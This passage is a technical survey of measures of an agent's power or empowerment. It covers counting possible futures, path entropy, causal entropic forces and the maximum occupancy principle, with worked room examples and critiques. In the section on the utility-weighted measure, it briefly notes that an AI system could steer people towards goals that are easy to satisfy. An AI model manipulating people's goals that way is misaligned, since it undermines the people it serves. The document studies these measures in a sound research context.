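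Independence is reasonable when all the options are about equally different from one another, so that none partly duplicates another. The no-choice axiom is reasonable when we have no reason to expect one option to be more useful than another. A choice among sealed boxes with unrelated contents, which the agent may open before choosing one, satisfies all three axioms. Ten boxes are then better than five, and because we know nothing about the contents, we can compare sets of boxes only by counting them. The Doors room is a fair approximation of this case if we don't know why the agent came in, but the Sand room is not, because we know what its options offer.

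The axioms also assume that the agent gets exactly the option it picks. Foster reports Bossert's observation that Pattanaik and Xu's framework excludes uncertainty, so an undesirable option can never come about by accident. The agent can't pick any of the 16 outcomes of the Dice room or the special outcomes of the Long-shot room, so they are not options. The theorem therefore gives no reason to count an outcome with a 3% chance the same as one that is certain.

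## What goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain

Counting futures takes into account only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. This does no harm on a dry floor or a chessboard, where each move has one certain result. When results are uncertain, though, a tiny change in probability can greatly change the count if it makes a new outcome possible, while a large change has no effect if the same outcomes remain possible.

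### One chance in a billion

Suppose that at each step on the floor of nine squares, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a gust of wind carries the agent to one of the squares at random, and otherwise everything works as before. An agent that takes one step per second will wait about 32 years, on average, for the first gust. But the possibility of a gust makes every square reachable from every other in a single step, so every entry of the matrix A is now 1. The number of one-step trajectories rises from five to nine at the centre and from three to nine at the corner, and both squares have 9ⁿ trajectories over n steps.

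The general argument goes as follows.

1. The count depends only on which transitions have a probability above zero.
2. So if an impossible transition becomes a one-in-a-billion transition, the count changes as much as if it had become almost certain.
3. If such tiny probabilities link every state to every other, all states have the same successors and therefore the same count at every horizon.
4. The count then ranks no state above any other, even if some of them leave the agent far better placed in practice.

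If the lock on a prisoner's cell has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing when he tries the door, the street is already among his possible futures, so giving him the key adds nothing to the count.

The count includes any outcome with a probability above zero, but nobody could detect the difference between zero and a tiny enough probability. To be 95% confident that an event's probability is below one in a billion, you would need about three billion trials in which it never happened. A modeller can also introduce tiny probabilities by accident. Engineers often describe a robot's positioning errors with a bell curve, which comes very close to zero but never reaches it. If the typical error is a centimetre, the curve gives an error of ten metres or more a probability with more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point, and the count still includes it.

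### Chance counted as choice

With larger probabilities, the problem is that the count doesn't show whether the agent or chance decides the outcome. This is why the Dice room, with 16 random outcomes, scores higher than the Doors room, with four that the agent can choose between. It also means that we could disconnect the agent's controls on the nine squares, so that it makes one of the five moves at random whatever it chooses, without changing the count. The agent would then control nothing, but every transition that was possible before would still be possible, so all the path counts and end-state counts would stay the same.

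Random disturbances can add possible futures, and they remove none as long as the old ones keep some probability. An agent that tries to maximise its count of possible futures will therefore favour noise.

The agent can lack control even when nothing is random, as in the examples of the Rubik's cube and the three orbiting stars. Both examples come from *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, an entry in the Agency Foundations Challenge, a two-week research contest in September 2023. The essay is anonymous because the judges read entries blind, and it seems never to have been formally published.

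The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable arrangements, according to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it as a test puzzle. That is about 65 bits (the base-2 logarithm), compared with 10 for the Sand room. The essay allows 94 turns to reach any arrangement, but this is an old upper bound, and mathematicians showed in 2010 that 20 are always enough. Learning a method would greatly increase what a novice can do with a cube, but the count would stay the same.

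Learning would help less with the stars, because their motion is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. The author points out that one could therefore inflate the count by making the world more chaotic.

### Measuring success at whatever the agent aims for

"Measuring an Agent's Power by Counting Its Possible Futures" proposes to measure whether an agent can reach a target when it tries. The probability of hitting the target exactly isn't quite enough, because it gives no credit for reaching a nearby state that may be almost as good. So the paper replaces the target with a *utility function* U, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and measures success by the average utility the agent gets when it tries to maximise U.

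That covers one goal. To cover many, the author gives each possible U a probability p(U), which is how likely it is to be what the agent eventually wants. Written out, the measure is

Σ p(U) × (expected value of U if the agent pursues U)

Most goals about particular arrangements of a cube add nearly their full value to an expert's measured power, but almost nothing to a novice's. Ways to suffer add almost nothing to anyone's power, because the utility functions that favour them have a probability close to zero.

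This differs from pursuing the average of all goals, because the author assumes that the agent will later know better what it wants. If you will learn tomorrow whether you need the garden or the kitchen, it is better to keep both within reach today than to settle in a corridor that is mediocre for either purpose. The corridor might be the best choice if you would never find out.

The author built a test environment from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may be irreversible. Each box must go to a target of its own colour, and some boxes hide their colour for the first two steps. When a colour was hidden, a small trained agent waited for it to appear. The author shows this in an animation but reports no success rates.

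A second Sokoban set-up compares the proposed measure with counting. A helper has five steps to push a box that a human can't get out alone. If it pushes the box up into a large room, the human can put it in eight different places. If it pushes the box into a corridor, the human can put it in only two or three, but these include the targets, where the human wants it. Counting therefore favours the large room, while the proposed measure favours the corridor. The author designed the level to make this point and worked through it by hand, so it illustrates the objection about worthless options but doesn't test how often the problem arises. It also doesn't address noise, because the result of each push is certain.

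The measure depends heavily on p(U), the probability assigned to each goal, and who should choose it remains an open question. The advice for now is to include very diverse goals and keep their probabilities fairly even. But if those goals include a different one for each arrangement of sand, the Sand room becomes valuable again, so treating goals evenly can bring back the problem with treating outcomes evenly. An AI system could also steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy, and one proposed safeguard is to limit how fast p(U) may change. It is also hard to separate what people achieve from what the world would have given them anyway.

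### Passing counts back through chance

A less ambitious response is to keep the count but treat chance differently from choice. The recursion for the path count adds the counts of all successors, whether the agent's choice or chance determines which one occurs. We could instead add across the agent's actions and average across chance outcomes. The result would then depend on which quantity we average.

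Suppose an agent can choose between two acts. The safe act leads to a state with 10 possible futures. The gamble leads, with probability 0.01, to a state with 10,000 possible futures, and otherwise to a state with only one. There are at least three ways to score the acts:

- Add the branches, as the plain count does. The gamble scores 10,000 + 1 = 10,001.
- Average the counts and then take the logarithm. The average is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 100.99, and its base-2 logarithm is 6.66.
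- Take the logarithm of each count and then average. Since log₂ 10,000 is 13.29 and log₂ 1 is zero, the gamble scores 0.01 × 13.29 = 0.13.

| Rule | Safe act | Gamble | The gamble wins if the chance of 10,000 futures is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the branches | 10 | 10,001 | 0 |
| Log of the average count | 3.32 bits | 6.66 bits | 0.09% |
| Average of the log | 3.32 bits | 0.13 bits | 25% |

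The second rule does use the probability, but it still accepts the gamble even when it fails 99 times in 100. Only the third favours safety, because its logarithm makes 10,000 futures worth four times as much as 10 futures, rather than a thousand times as much.

Economists use the same flattening to describe caution about money. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives the example of a choice between a certain €10,000 and a 1% chance of €1,000,001. Many people would plausibly prefer the certain €10,000, although the gamble pays slightly more on average. A utility function that rises more and more slowly as the amount grows explains this preference.

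Whether to be equally cautious about futures is a separate choice, and general principles don't seem to settle it. Heitzig and Potham study how to combine scores for total human power across chance outcomes. They derive from a few consistency assumptions that the combined score must have the form F(E[f(x)]), where x is the score for each outcome, E is the average over outcomes, and f and F are increasing functions. If adding the same amount to every score must also leave the ranking unchanged, only three kinds of f remain: a straight line, an exponential that curves upwards and one that curves downwards. If x is the logarithm of a count, the average of the log uses the straight line and the log of the average uses the upward curve. Both satisfy the conditions, but they rank the gamble differently because they reflect different attitudes to risk.

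Adding the branches doesn't have this form because it ignores the probabilities. This is a good argument against the plain count, even for someone who likes long shots.

Averaging also leaves some of the problems with noise unsolved. Every outcome in the four rooms is final, so it leaves one future, and each button scores log₂ 1 = 0 under both averaging rules. When the buttons are added together, the total depends only on how many there are, so the Doors, Dice and Long-shot rooms all get 2 bits and the Sand room gets 10.

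We could merge buttons that have identical effects, which would lower the Dice room's score to zero. But a tiny bias in each button's dice would make all four buttons different again and restore the 2 bits. The Long-shot room would have the same score as the Doors room in both cases. The averaging rules don't measure how *much* the buttons' effects differ, whereas empowerment does.

### Optimism in control as inference

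Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, uses the log of the average in a method called control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how the method turns the search for a good plan into a probability problem, in which one assumes that the agent behaved optimally and infers what it probably did.

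Each step of a trajectory gets an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal. The probability of "yes" is eʳ, where r is the reward at that step. (Rewards can't be positive here, or the probability would exceed 1.) Given that every answer is "yes", the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

(its probability under the environment's own rules) × e^(total reward)

In a deterministic world, the first factor only separates possible from impossible trajectories. If we also set all rewards to zero, every possible trajectory becomes equally likely, and a state's value under the method is the logarithm of the number of action sequences available from it. When different actions always lead to different states, this is the logarithm of the path count.

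In a stochastic world, the value of an action becomes its reward plus the logarithm of the average of e^V, where V is the value of the next state. With zero rewards, this is the log of the average count, the rule under which the agent accepted the gamble. Levine calls the values optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if terrible outcomes are far more likely. An agent that relies on these values may take extreme risks.

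The method is optimistic because it assumes success. In the gamble, the 0.01 probability of having 10,000 futures contributes 100 to the average of 100.99, so assuming success raises the inferred probability that the gamble paid off from 1% to 99%. According to Levine, the method lets the agent assume that it partly controls the environment's random behaviour as well as its own actions.

Levine fixes this by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and inferring only the policy. An action's value is then its reward plus the average of V, which corresponds to the average of the log. This value can't be higher than the optimistic one, because the average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Levine also derives the corrected rule as the closest approximation to the original problem that an agent can reach by changing only its policy.

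This gives a principled reason to reject optimism about luck, but it doesn't prove that we should average logarithms of counts. The logarithm comes from assuming that the probability of "yes" is eʳ. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls that assumption "peculiar and arbitrary" and says it is widely accepted because it is mathematically convenient. Levine had earlier conceded that it might seem so at first, but defended it because it leads to natural results.

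### Making all paths equally likely

Equal weights would have a plain meaning if an agent could act so that its trajectories were equally likely. Choosing each possible next square with equal probability doesn't achieve this. On the dry floor of nine squares, an agent can get from corner 1 to its neighbour 2 in two steps by waiting and then moving, or by moving and then waiting. A corner has three possible next squares and an edge square has four, so the trajectory (1, 1, 2) has probability ⅓ × ⅓, or about 0.111, while (1, 2, 2) has probability ⅓ × ¼, or about 0.083.

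Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, describe a walk that removes the difference. It uses the matrix A, its largest eigenvalue λ, and the matching eigenvector ψ, which assigns a positive number to every state. The probability of stepping from state i to state j is

P(j | i) = (Aᵢⱼ / λ) × (ψⱼ / ψᵢ)

The walker therefore favours squares with a larger ψ, which are those with more long trajectories ahead of them. On the small floor, λ is about 3.83, and ψ is 1 for a corner, √2 for an edge square and 2 for the centre. When we multiply the probabilities along a path, every intermediate ψ appears once on top and once below, so they all cancel. A path of t steps has the probability

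(1 / λᵗ) × (ψ at the end / ψ at the start)

All paths of the same length between the same endpoints are thus equally likely. Both (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) now have a probability of about 0.096. *From Maximal Entropy Random Walk to quantum thermodynamics* (2011) identifies this walk as the only random walk with that property. Paths that end in different places can still have different probabilities. For example, a path from the corner to the centre is twice as likely as one of the same length back to the corner. For a fixed horizon of n steps, an agent can make all its trajectories exactly equally likely by moving to each next state s′ with probability Nₙ₋₁(s′) / Nₙ(s).

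The walk has the largest entropy per step of any random process on the same squares. Burda and colleagues prove this by showing that its entropy grows by log λ per step, the same rate as the logarithm of the number of paths. On the small floor, this rate is about 1.94 bits per step, compared with 1.90 for a walker that chooses evenly among the next squares.

Over many steps, such slight preferences can have large effects. Burda and colleagues removed a small fraction of the links from a grid of 40 by 40 squares. An ordinary walker spends three quarters as much time on a square missing one link as on an intact one. The maximal-entropy walker eventually spends most of its time in a single, nearly circular region that happens to have no missing links. It favors this region so strongly because it treats long trajectories equally, and slightly more exits at every step multiply into vastly more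 trajectories.

So far, we have assumed the walker chooses its own steps. *Maximal Entropy Random Walks in Z* (2025) covers a more general case in which each move has a weight. Between fixed endpoints, the probability of a path of a given length is proportional to the product of its moves' weights. If every possible move has the same weight, all these paths are equally likely, but unequal weights usually make some paths more likely than others.

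When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may be unable to make them equally likely. To do so for the five outcomes of the Long-shot room, it would have to obtain a special outcome 80% of the time, but no way of pressing the buttons produces one more than 3% of the time. Weighting the five outcomes equally therefore assumes that the agent can control chance, an assumption that Levine removes.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

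Equal weights are easier to defend when the probabilities are unknown. Decision theorists distinguish decisions under *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under *uncertainty*, where they are not. Under the *principle of indifference*, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, we treat outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to expect one more than another. A newcomer to the Long-shot room who sees only a list of five possible outcomes could reasonably start with equal weights.

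When the agent doesn't know the odds of the gamble above, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The good result has a probability of 99.99% if the agent treats all 10,001 futures as equally likely, but 50% if it treats the two branches as equally likely. If it learns that the good result is behind a door that only one of 100 identical keys will open, and it may try only one key, the natural division gives 1%. The average of the log favours the gamble in the first two cases and the safe act in the last.

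The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two hours to cover 100 kilometres. If all times are equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 50%. But its average speed was between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour, and if all speeds are equally likely, that chance is 67%.

Some situations divide naturally into equally likely cases, such as the faces of a die or the 100 identical keys. A model's states rarely have this symmetry. The modeller usually chooses the level of detail for convenience and has no reason to make the states equally probable.

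People don't have to value unknown chances as highly as known ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, one box contains equal numbers of black and white balls and another contains an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first box, whichever colour wins. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains that they may well consider all mixtures equally likely but still value the second box less because they distrust their own model.

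Ignorance also tends to fade with experience. After a thousand presses in the Long-shot room, the newcomer will have seen about 970 dull outcomes and should no longer treat the five possibilities as equally likely, but the count stays at five. Even when outcomes are equally likely, that does not show that the agent has control over them. Indifference gives exactly the right probabilities for the 16 outcomes of the Dice room, but the room's high score is as misleading as before.

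### Setting a minimum probability

A simple repair is to count an outcome only if some policy gives it at least a set probability. Any sensible minimum excludes the gust of wind and the failing lock. In the four rooms, the scores are:

| Minimum probability | Doors | Dice | Long-shot | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 4 | 16 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 5% | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
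| 99% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |

With a minimum probability of 10%, the Doors room scores higher than the Dice room, as most people would expect. The Long-shot room scores one point, for the dull outcome that happens 97% of the time. The Sand room keeps its full score because its defect has nothing to do with probability.

Setting a minimum probability moves the sudden jump but doesn't remove it. If the minimum is 5%, an outcome with a probability of 4.9% isn't counted, while one with a probability of 5.1% counts as much as a certain outcome. The gamble scores 10,001 if the minimum is 1% and 1 if it is 2%.

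The level of detail also matters more than before. If each state in the Doors room also records one of 20 equally likely kinds of weather, no combination of door and weather has a probability above 5%. A minimum probability of 10% then reduces the room's score from 4 to zero, although the agent can still choose its door.

Whole trajectories also become less likely as the horizon grows. On the icy floor, where a step succeeds with probability 0.8, a trajectory with three successful moves has a probability of 0.51, and one with four has a probability of 0.41. If the minimum is 50%, no trajectory that moves to a new square at each of four steps is counted. End states are less affected because the agent can try again after a slip. It can reach the next square within two steps with a probability of 0.96.

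With a minimum above 50%, chance alone can never produce a score above 1. Two different end states can't both have a probability above 50% under the same policy, so if two or more pass the test, the agent must be able to make different ones likely by behaving differently. But this minimum can also hide large differences in power. A person who could get any one of ten jobs with a probability of 45% by applying for it would score zero for jobs, the same as someone whom no employer would consider.

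## Path entropy: weighting trajectories by probability

Entropy avoids the sudden jump that a minimum probability leaves, because a future's contribution shrinks smoothly to nothing as the future becomes less likely. The *path entropy* of a state is the entropy of the trajectories that start there:

H = −Σ P(τ) log₂ P(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory and P(τ) is its probability. Path entropy equals the logarithm of the path count only when all trajectories are equally likely.

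On the nine-square floor, a one-in-a-billion gust of wind raised the centre's one-step path count from five to nine. For an agent that picks its moves at random, the path entropy is about 2.32 bits, and the same gust raises it by less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

### Scoring the rooms

Probabilities depend on how the agent behaves, so we can't calculate an entropy without choosing a policy. Suppose the agent presses each button equally often. In the Long-shot room, the dull outcome then has a probability of 0.97 and each of the four special outcomes has a probability of 0.03/4 = 0.0075. The entropy is

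0.97 × 0.044 + 4 × 0.0075 × 7.06 = 0.25 bits

| Room | Path count | Log of the count (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely futures with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dice | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Long-shot | 5 | 2.32 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Sand | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

The Long-shot room now scores only slightly higher than a room with a single future, which seems fair because 97 days in 100 end the same way there. The other rooms' scores are the logarithms of their old ones, so the Dice room still scores higher than the Doors room.

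As with the two coin machines, entropy doesn't depend on whether the agent or chance decides the outcome. If we add a window to the Doors room and the state records which of 20 equally likely kinds of weather is outside, the score rises from 2 bits to 6.32, even though the only new thing the agent can do is look at the weather.

### Causal entropic forces

The best-known use of path entropy comes from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways to be crumpled than to be straight, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, extend the idea from present arrangements to future paths. They define the path entropy S(x, τ) of a system in state x, where τ is now the horizon, and imagine a force

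F = T ∇S(x, τ)

The gradient ∇S points in the direction where path entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The system therefore moves towards states with more varied futures. The only free parameters are T and the horizon, and there is no goal or reward.

The variety has to come from somewhere. In the simulations, a surrounding heat bath gives the forced parts of the system a random kick at regular intervals, and ordinary mechanics governs what happens in between. The force then works out as an average over possible first kicks, in which a kick counts for more if it opens up more diverse paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer tried this on four systems:

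- *Particle in a box.* The force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box, the point farthest from the walls.
- *Cart and pole.* The force acted only on a cart, from which a pole hung down. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer's informal explanation is that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle.
- *Tool use.* A large disc stood for an animal, a small disc for a tool, and a third disc lay inside a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked the small one into the tube, which freed the third disc, and the large disc then pushed it around.
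- *Cooperation.* Two discs in separate compartments could pull a target object towards them by pushing down on the two handles of a string, but only if they pushed together. The force acted on each disc independently. They lined up, pushed down in tandem and brought the target within reach.

The behaviours appeared only if the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics (to lift the pole, for example) and the horizon was long enough for the relevant motion to happen. Wissner-Gross and Freer say the last two results were, to their knowledge, the first in which a simple physical process passed such tests of animal cognition. They suggest that causal entropic forces might provide a general, even universal, model of adaptive behaviour.

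Their path entropy covers every part of the system, including the parts the force doesn't act on, which helps explain the tool-use result. A loose disc has many more possible paths than one stuck in a tube, so freeing the disc raises the score whether or not the "animal" has any use for it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer also state that the force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic. Each starting state then has exactly one future, so path entropy is zero everywhere and has no gradient. A path count avoids this problem because it includes every trajectory that some policy could produce. Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory has random kicks instead of policies and choices, so it measures how much could happen *to* the system.

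### What the critics said

The first criticism, by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis, was mostly about how much the theory could explain. It appeared in a *New Yorker* essay called "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything". The blog post *Causal Entropic Force!* (2014) reprints part of the essay, in which they summarise the principle as a drive towards whatever state has the most options for future change. They also complained that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave this way.

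The science writer Philip Ball first defended the paper and then partly changed his mind. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) replies that imagining a rule and working out its consequences is a respectable habit in physics, and he found the paper itself sober. But he came to see that the critics' main target was a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, which claimed that the company's software could reproduce complex human behaviours and earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball thought these claims were exaggerated and saw no evidence for them. Davis thought the disagreement came partly from training, since physicists enjoy a simple equation that produces something a little like intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want a theory that explains or computes more than existing ones do.

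None of this casts doubt on the link between the formula and the simulations. Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, does. His argument depends on the fact that path entropy adds up step by step. The probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. So the path entropy from a starting state x₀ is

S(x₀) = s(x₀) + average of s(x₁) + average of s(x₂) + …

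where s(x) is the uncertainty about the next step from state x, and each average covers the states the system might have reached by then.

Suppose an agent on the nine-square floor picks one of its five actions at random at every step. From the centre, the five actions lead to five different squares, so s is 2.32 bits. From the middle square of an edge, s is 1.92 bits. From a corner, two of the actions run into a wall and have the same result as staying, so s is 1.37 bits. Over two steps, the path entropy is 4.32 bits from the centre and 2.96 bits from a corner, so a causal entropic force would push the agent to the centre.

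If the grid has no walls and wraps around, an agent that leaves by the east side comes back in on the west, and likewise for north and south. Every square then has five different neighbours, counting itself, and s is 2.32 bits everywhere. The path entropy over n steps is 2.32 × n from every square, so the force is zero.

Kappen argues that all of Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations are like the second floor. At each step, the system moves according to ordinary mechanics, plus a random kick drawn from a bell curve. The entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is log₂(σ√(2πe)), which depends on its width but not its centre. Gravity, momentum and the lean of the pole only shift the centre. If the kicks are equally strong everywhere, the entropy of each step, s, is the same in every state, so the path entropy is the number of steps times s, and its gradient is zero.

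The walls of the box don't change this if particles bounce off them elastically, as Kappen says they do in all four examples. He treats a bounced path as the mirror image of one that would have continued through the wall, so bouncing doesn't reduce the variety of paths. A bounced particle may reach the same spot as one that never touched the wall, but with a different velocity, which is also part of the state. On the nine-square floor, by contrast, bumping into a wall and standing still are the same trajectory.

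Path entropy doesn't reflect the intuition that an upright pole has a more open future than a hanging one, because once we know the path so far, the next kick adds the same amount of uncertainty wherever the pole is. An entropy of end states would reflect it. Near the upright position, a tiny kick soon grows into a large difference in angle, so the later angle is harder to predict.

Kappen allows some exceptions:

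- If the noise is stronger in some states than in others, s varies and there can be a force.
- If walls absorb the particle instead of reflecting it, paths can end early and the starting position matters. The behaviour would then be entirely due to the walls.
- If the path leaves out some of the system's moving parts, the next step no longer depends only on the recorded state and the simple sum fails. This might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention any such requirement.
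- If time is continuous, path entropy diverges as the steps get shorter, so it needs replacing with an entropy *relative* to some reference motion. Relative entropy can depend on the starting state and might produce the force, but the paper doesn't specify a reference.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply. Kappen's argument is consistent with the reported motion of the simulated discs, but it means that the published formula doesn't explain that motion, at least for the two simplest systems.

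### The maximum occupancy principle

A later theory, the maximum occupancy principle, separates an agent's choices from the noise around it. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that the goal of behaviour is to "occupy" as much of the space of future paths as possible, and that food and other rewards matter only because they allow the agent to keep moving.

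An agent that follows the principle chooses its policy to maximise

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first term inside the brackets is *action entropy*, the uncertainty about which action the agent will take in its current state. The second is *state entropy*, the uncertainty about the next state that remains once we know the action. α and β weight the two terms, and γ again discounts later steps. A dead agent has only one "action", staying dead, so both entropies are zero from then on. The agent therefore avoids dying without any explicit reward for survival.

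Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also give an argument for using entropy. They assume that the gain C from a transition depends only on its probability p, is larger for rarer transitions, and changes smoothly with p. They also assume that the expected gain over two steps is always the sum of the expected gains of each step. The gain must then be C(p) = −k ln p for some positive k, and its average is an entropy. The logarithm comes mainly from the additivity assumption, which requires C(pq) = C(p) + C(q) for two successive transitions with probabilities p and q.

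The second assumption is the doubtful one for a measure of power. A transition can be rare because the agent seldom chooses it or because chance seldom allows it, and under this assumption the agent is rewarded for both. The theorem therefore gives equal weights, α = β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues later generalise it to allow separate weights, and unless they say otherwise, their experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, which gives chance no weight.

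### From action entropy back to counting

The best possible value satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp[ (β/α) H(S′ | s, a) + (γ/α) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The outer sum covers the available actions. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its exponential term, so it takes actions with better prospects more often but doesn't always take the same one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution and that a computer can find it by applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess.

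With action entropy alone (α = 1, β = 0), no discounting (γ = 1), a finite horizon of n steps, and an environment with no randomness, the value of a state s is log Mₙ(s), where Mₙ(s) is the number of sequences of n actions that the agent could take from s. The value is also the logarithm of a count in control as inference with zero rewards.

1. Each action a now leads to one certain state s′, so the equation becomes Vₙ(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Vₙ₋₁(s′)), with V₀ = 0 at the horizon.
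2. The recursion is the same as for the path count, except that it adds over actions instead of distinct successors: Mₙ(s) = Σₐ Mₙ₋₁(s′), with M₀ = 1.
3. At the horizon, V₀ = ln M₀, since both sides are zero.
4. If Vₙ₋₁ = ln Mₙ₋₁ in every state, then exp(Vₙ₋₁(s′)) = Mₙ₋₁(s′), and step 1 gives Vₙ(s) = ln Σₐ Mₙ₋₁(s′) = ln Mₙ(s).

By induction, the value is ln Mₙ(s) for every horizon. The agent reaches it by making all its action sequences equally likely.

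This is a count of action sequences, which may differ from the path count. On the nine-square floor, an agent that can always try all five actions has 5ⁿ sequences from every square, so the centre loses its advantage. If walking into a wall is not an available action, the two counts agree. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remove the moves into walls. Otherwise, their agents would have no reason to prefer open space to a corner.

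When results are random, the equation with β = 0 becomes the average-of-the-log rule from the previous section, which turned down the gamble but gave credit even for buttons that do nothing. With α = 1, the rooms score as follows (in bits):

| Room | Action entropy only (β = 0) | Action and state entropy (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 2 | 2 |
| Dice | 2 | 6 |
| Long-shot | 2 | 2.19 |
| Sand | 10 | 10 |

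With no weight on chance, the Doors and Dice rooms still tie. Giving chance the same weight as choice makes the Dice room look three times as good as the Doors room. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β, which would penalise unpredictable results, approximates empowerment, but don't test this.

### Four rooms, one of them noisy

Their main experiment takes place in a building with four connected rooms of 5 × 5 squares (unrelated to the four rooms in the table). In open space, the agent can move in any of eight directions or stay put. It carries up to 100 units of energy, uses one each step, and dies at zero. Each room has a food source in one corner. The squares, including the openings between rooms, combine with the energy levels to give 10,504 states.

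Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared three agents in episodes of 50,000 steps, with γ set to 0.99. The first maximised action entropy. The second received a reward for each step it survived and a tiny bonus for food, but acted at random 45% of the time, a rate they chose so that it lived about as long as the first. The third moved entirely at random.

The entropy agent entered all four rooms and visited every square unless food provided very little energy. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before it had seen much of the building. When the entropy agent was low on energy, it headed almost directly for food, because starving would have left it with no future actions.

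In a second experiment, one room was noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it jumped at random to a neighbouring square or stayed where it was. This is a spatial version of the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching random static on a television because it can never predict it. Food now filled the agent's energy store completely. The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β rose, and less as γ rose. With β at 0.3, the agent could either favour the noisy room or avoid it, depending on how far ahead it looked.

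The agent avoided the noisy room because it couldn't reliably reach food there and would eventually have starved. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present this as a trade-off between immediate and future variety, and it does show that a far-sighted agent isn't necessarily drawn to noise. But if the agent didn't need to eat, looking further ahead would give it no reason to leave, since the noise would keep adding entropy. With β at zero, such an agent would also have little reason to care whether its actions worked.

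They found a similar pattern with a pole on a cart. The pole could lean up to 36 degrees before the agent "died". The entropy agent kept it swinging from side to side, while an agent rewarded for survival held it nearly upright. Then they made the controls unreliable on the right half of the track, where a push failed with probability η. With β = 0, the agent spent less time there as η rose. With β = 1, it spent the most time there at an intermediate value of η. This makes sense because a control that always fails is as predictable as one that always works.

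Maximizing state entropy can also produce behavior that looks like kindness. In another simulation, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet, which moved at random. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. As β rose to 1, the agent left it open nearly all the time, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism. In a sense, the agent gives up some variety in its own actions for the pet's sake, but the pet counts only as a source of unpredictable movement. An inanimate object that moved at random and needed the same space would have had the same effect.

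### Entropy relative to a default policy

Many methods in reinforcement learning measure an agent's action entropy relative to a default policy. The agent pays a penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for departing from the default. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the score for each step is

H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|

where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s. The second term cancels exactly what the maximum occupancy principle rewards. An agent choosing evenly has an entropy of 2 bits in the Doors room and 10 in the Sand room, but the corrections are also 2 and 10 bits, so both rooms score zero.

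The highest possible score is zero, and a dead agent also gets zero because its only action is the default. An agent with no other reward therefore has no reason to prefer a state with many actions to one with few, or life to death. The best it can do is move at random. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such an agent in the four-room building, it soon died.

One could fix this by giving the default policy the same list of actions in every state, including death. The correction is then a constant, and the preference for more actions returns. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find that hard to justify, because the default would include actions that the agent can't take. Kappen's continuous-time version of path entropy has a related problem because it also compares the system with a reference, and the choice of reference partly determines which states score well.

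### A comparison with active inference

*Active inference*, a rival to Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' principle, is a theory in which an agent acts both to reach states it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the two on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. Each agent could store 30 units of energy, and a full source provided 15. The active-inference agent had no preference among states except to avoid running out of energy. The occupancy agent maximised only action entropy.

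The occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the two sources. When its energy fell to about 15, it became much more predictable and went for food. The active-inference agent settled near one source and survived for a long time when it consistently took its best action. An empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead also stayed near one source.

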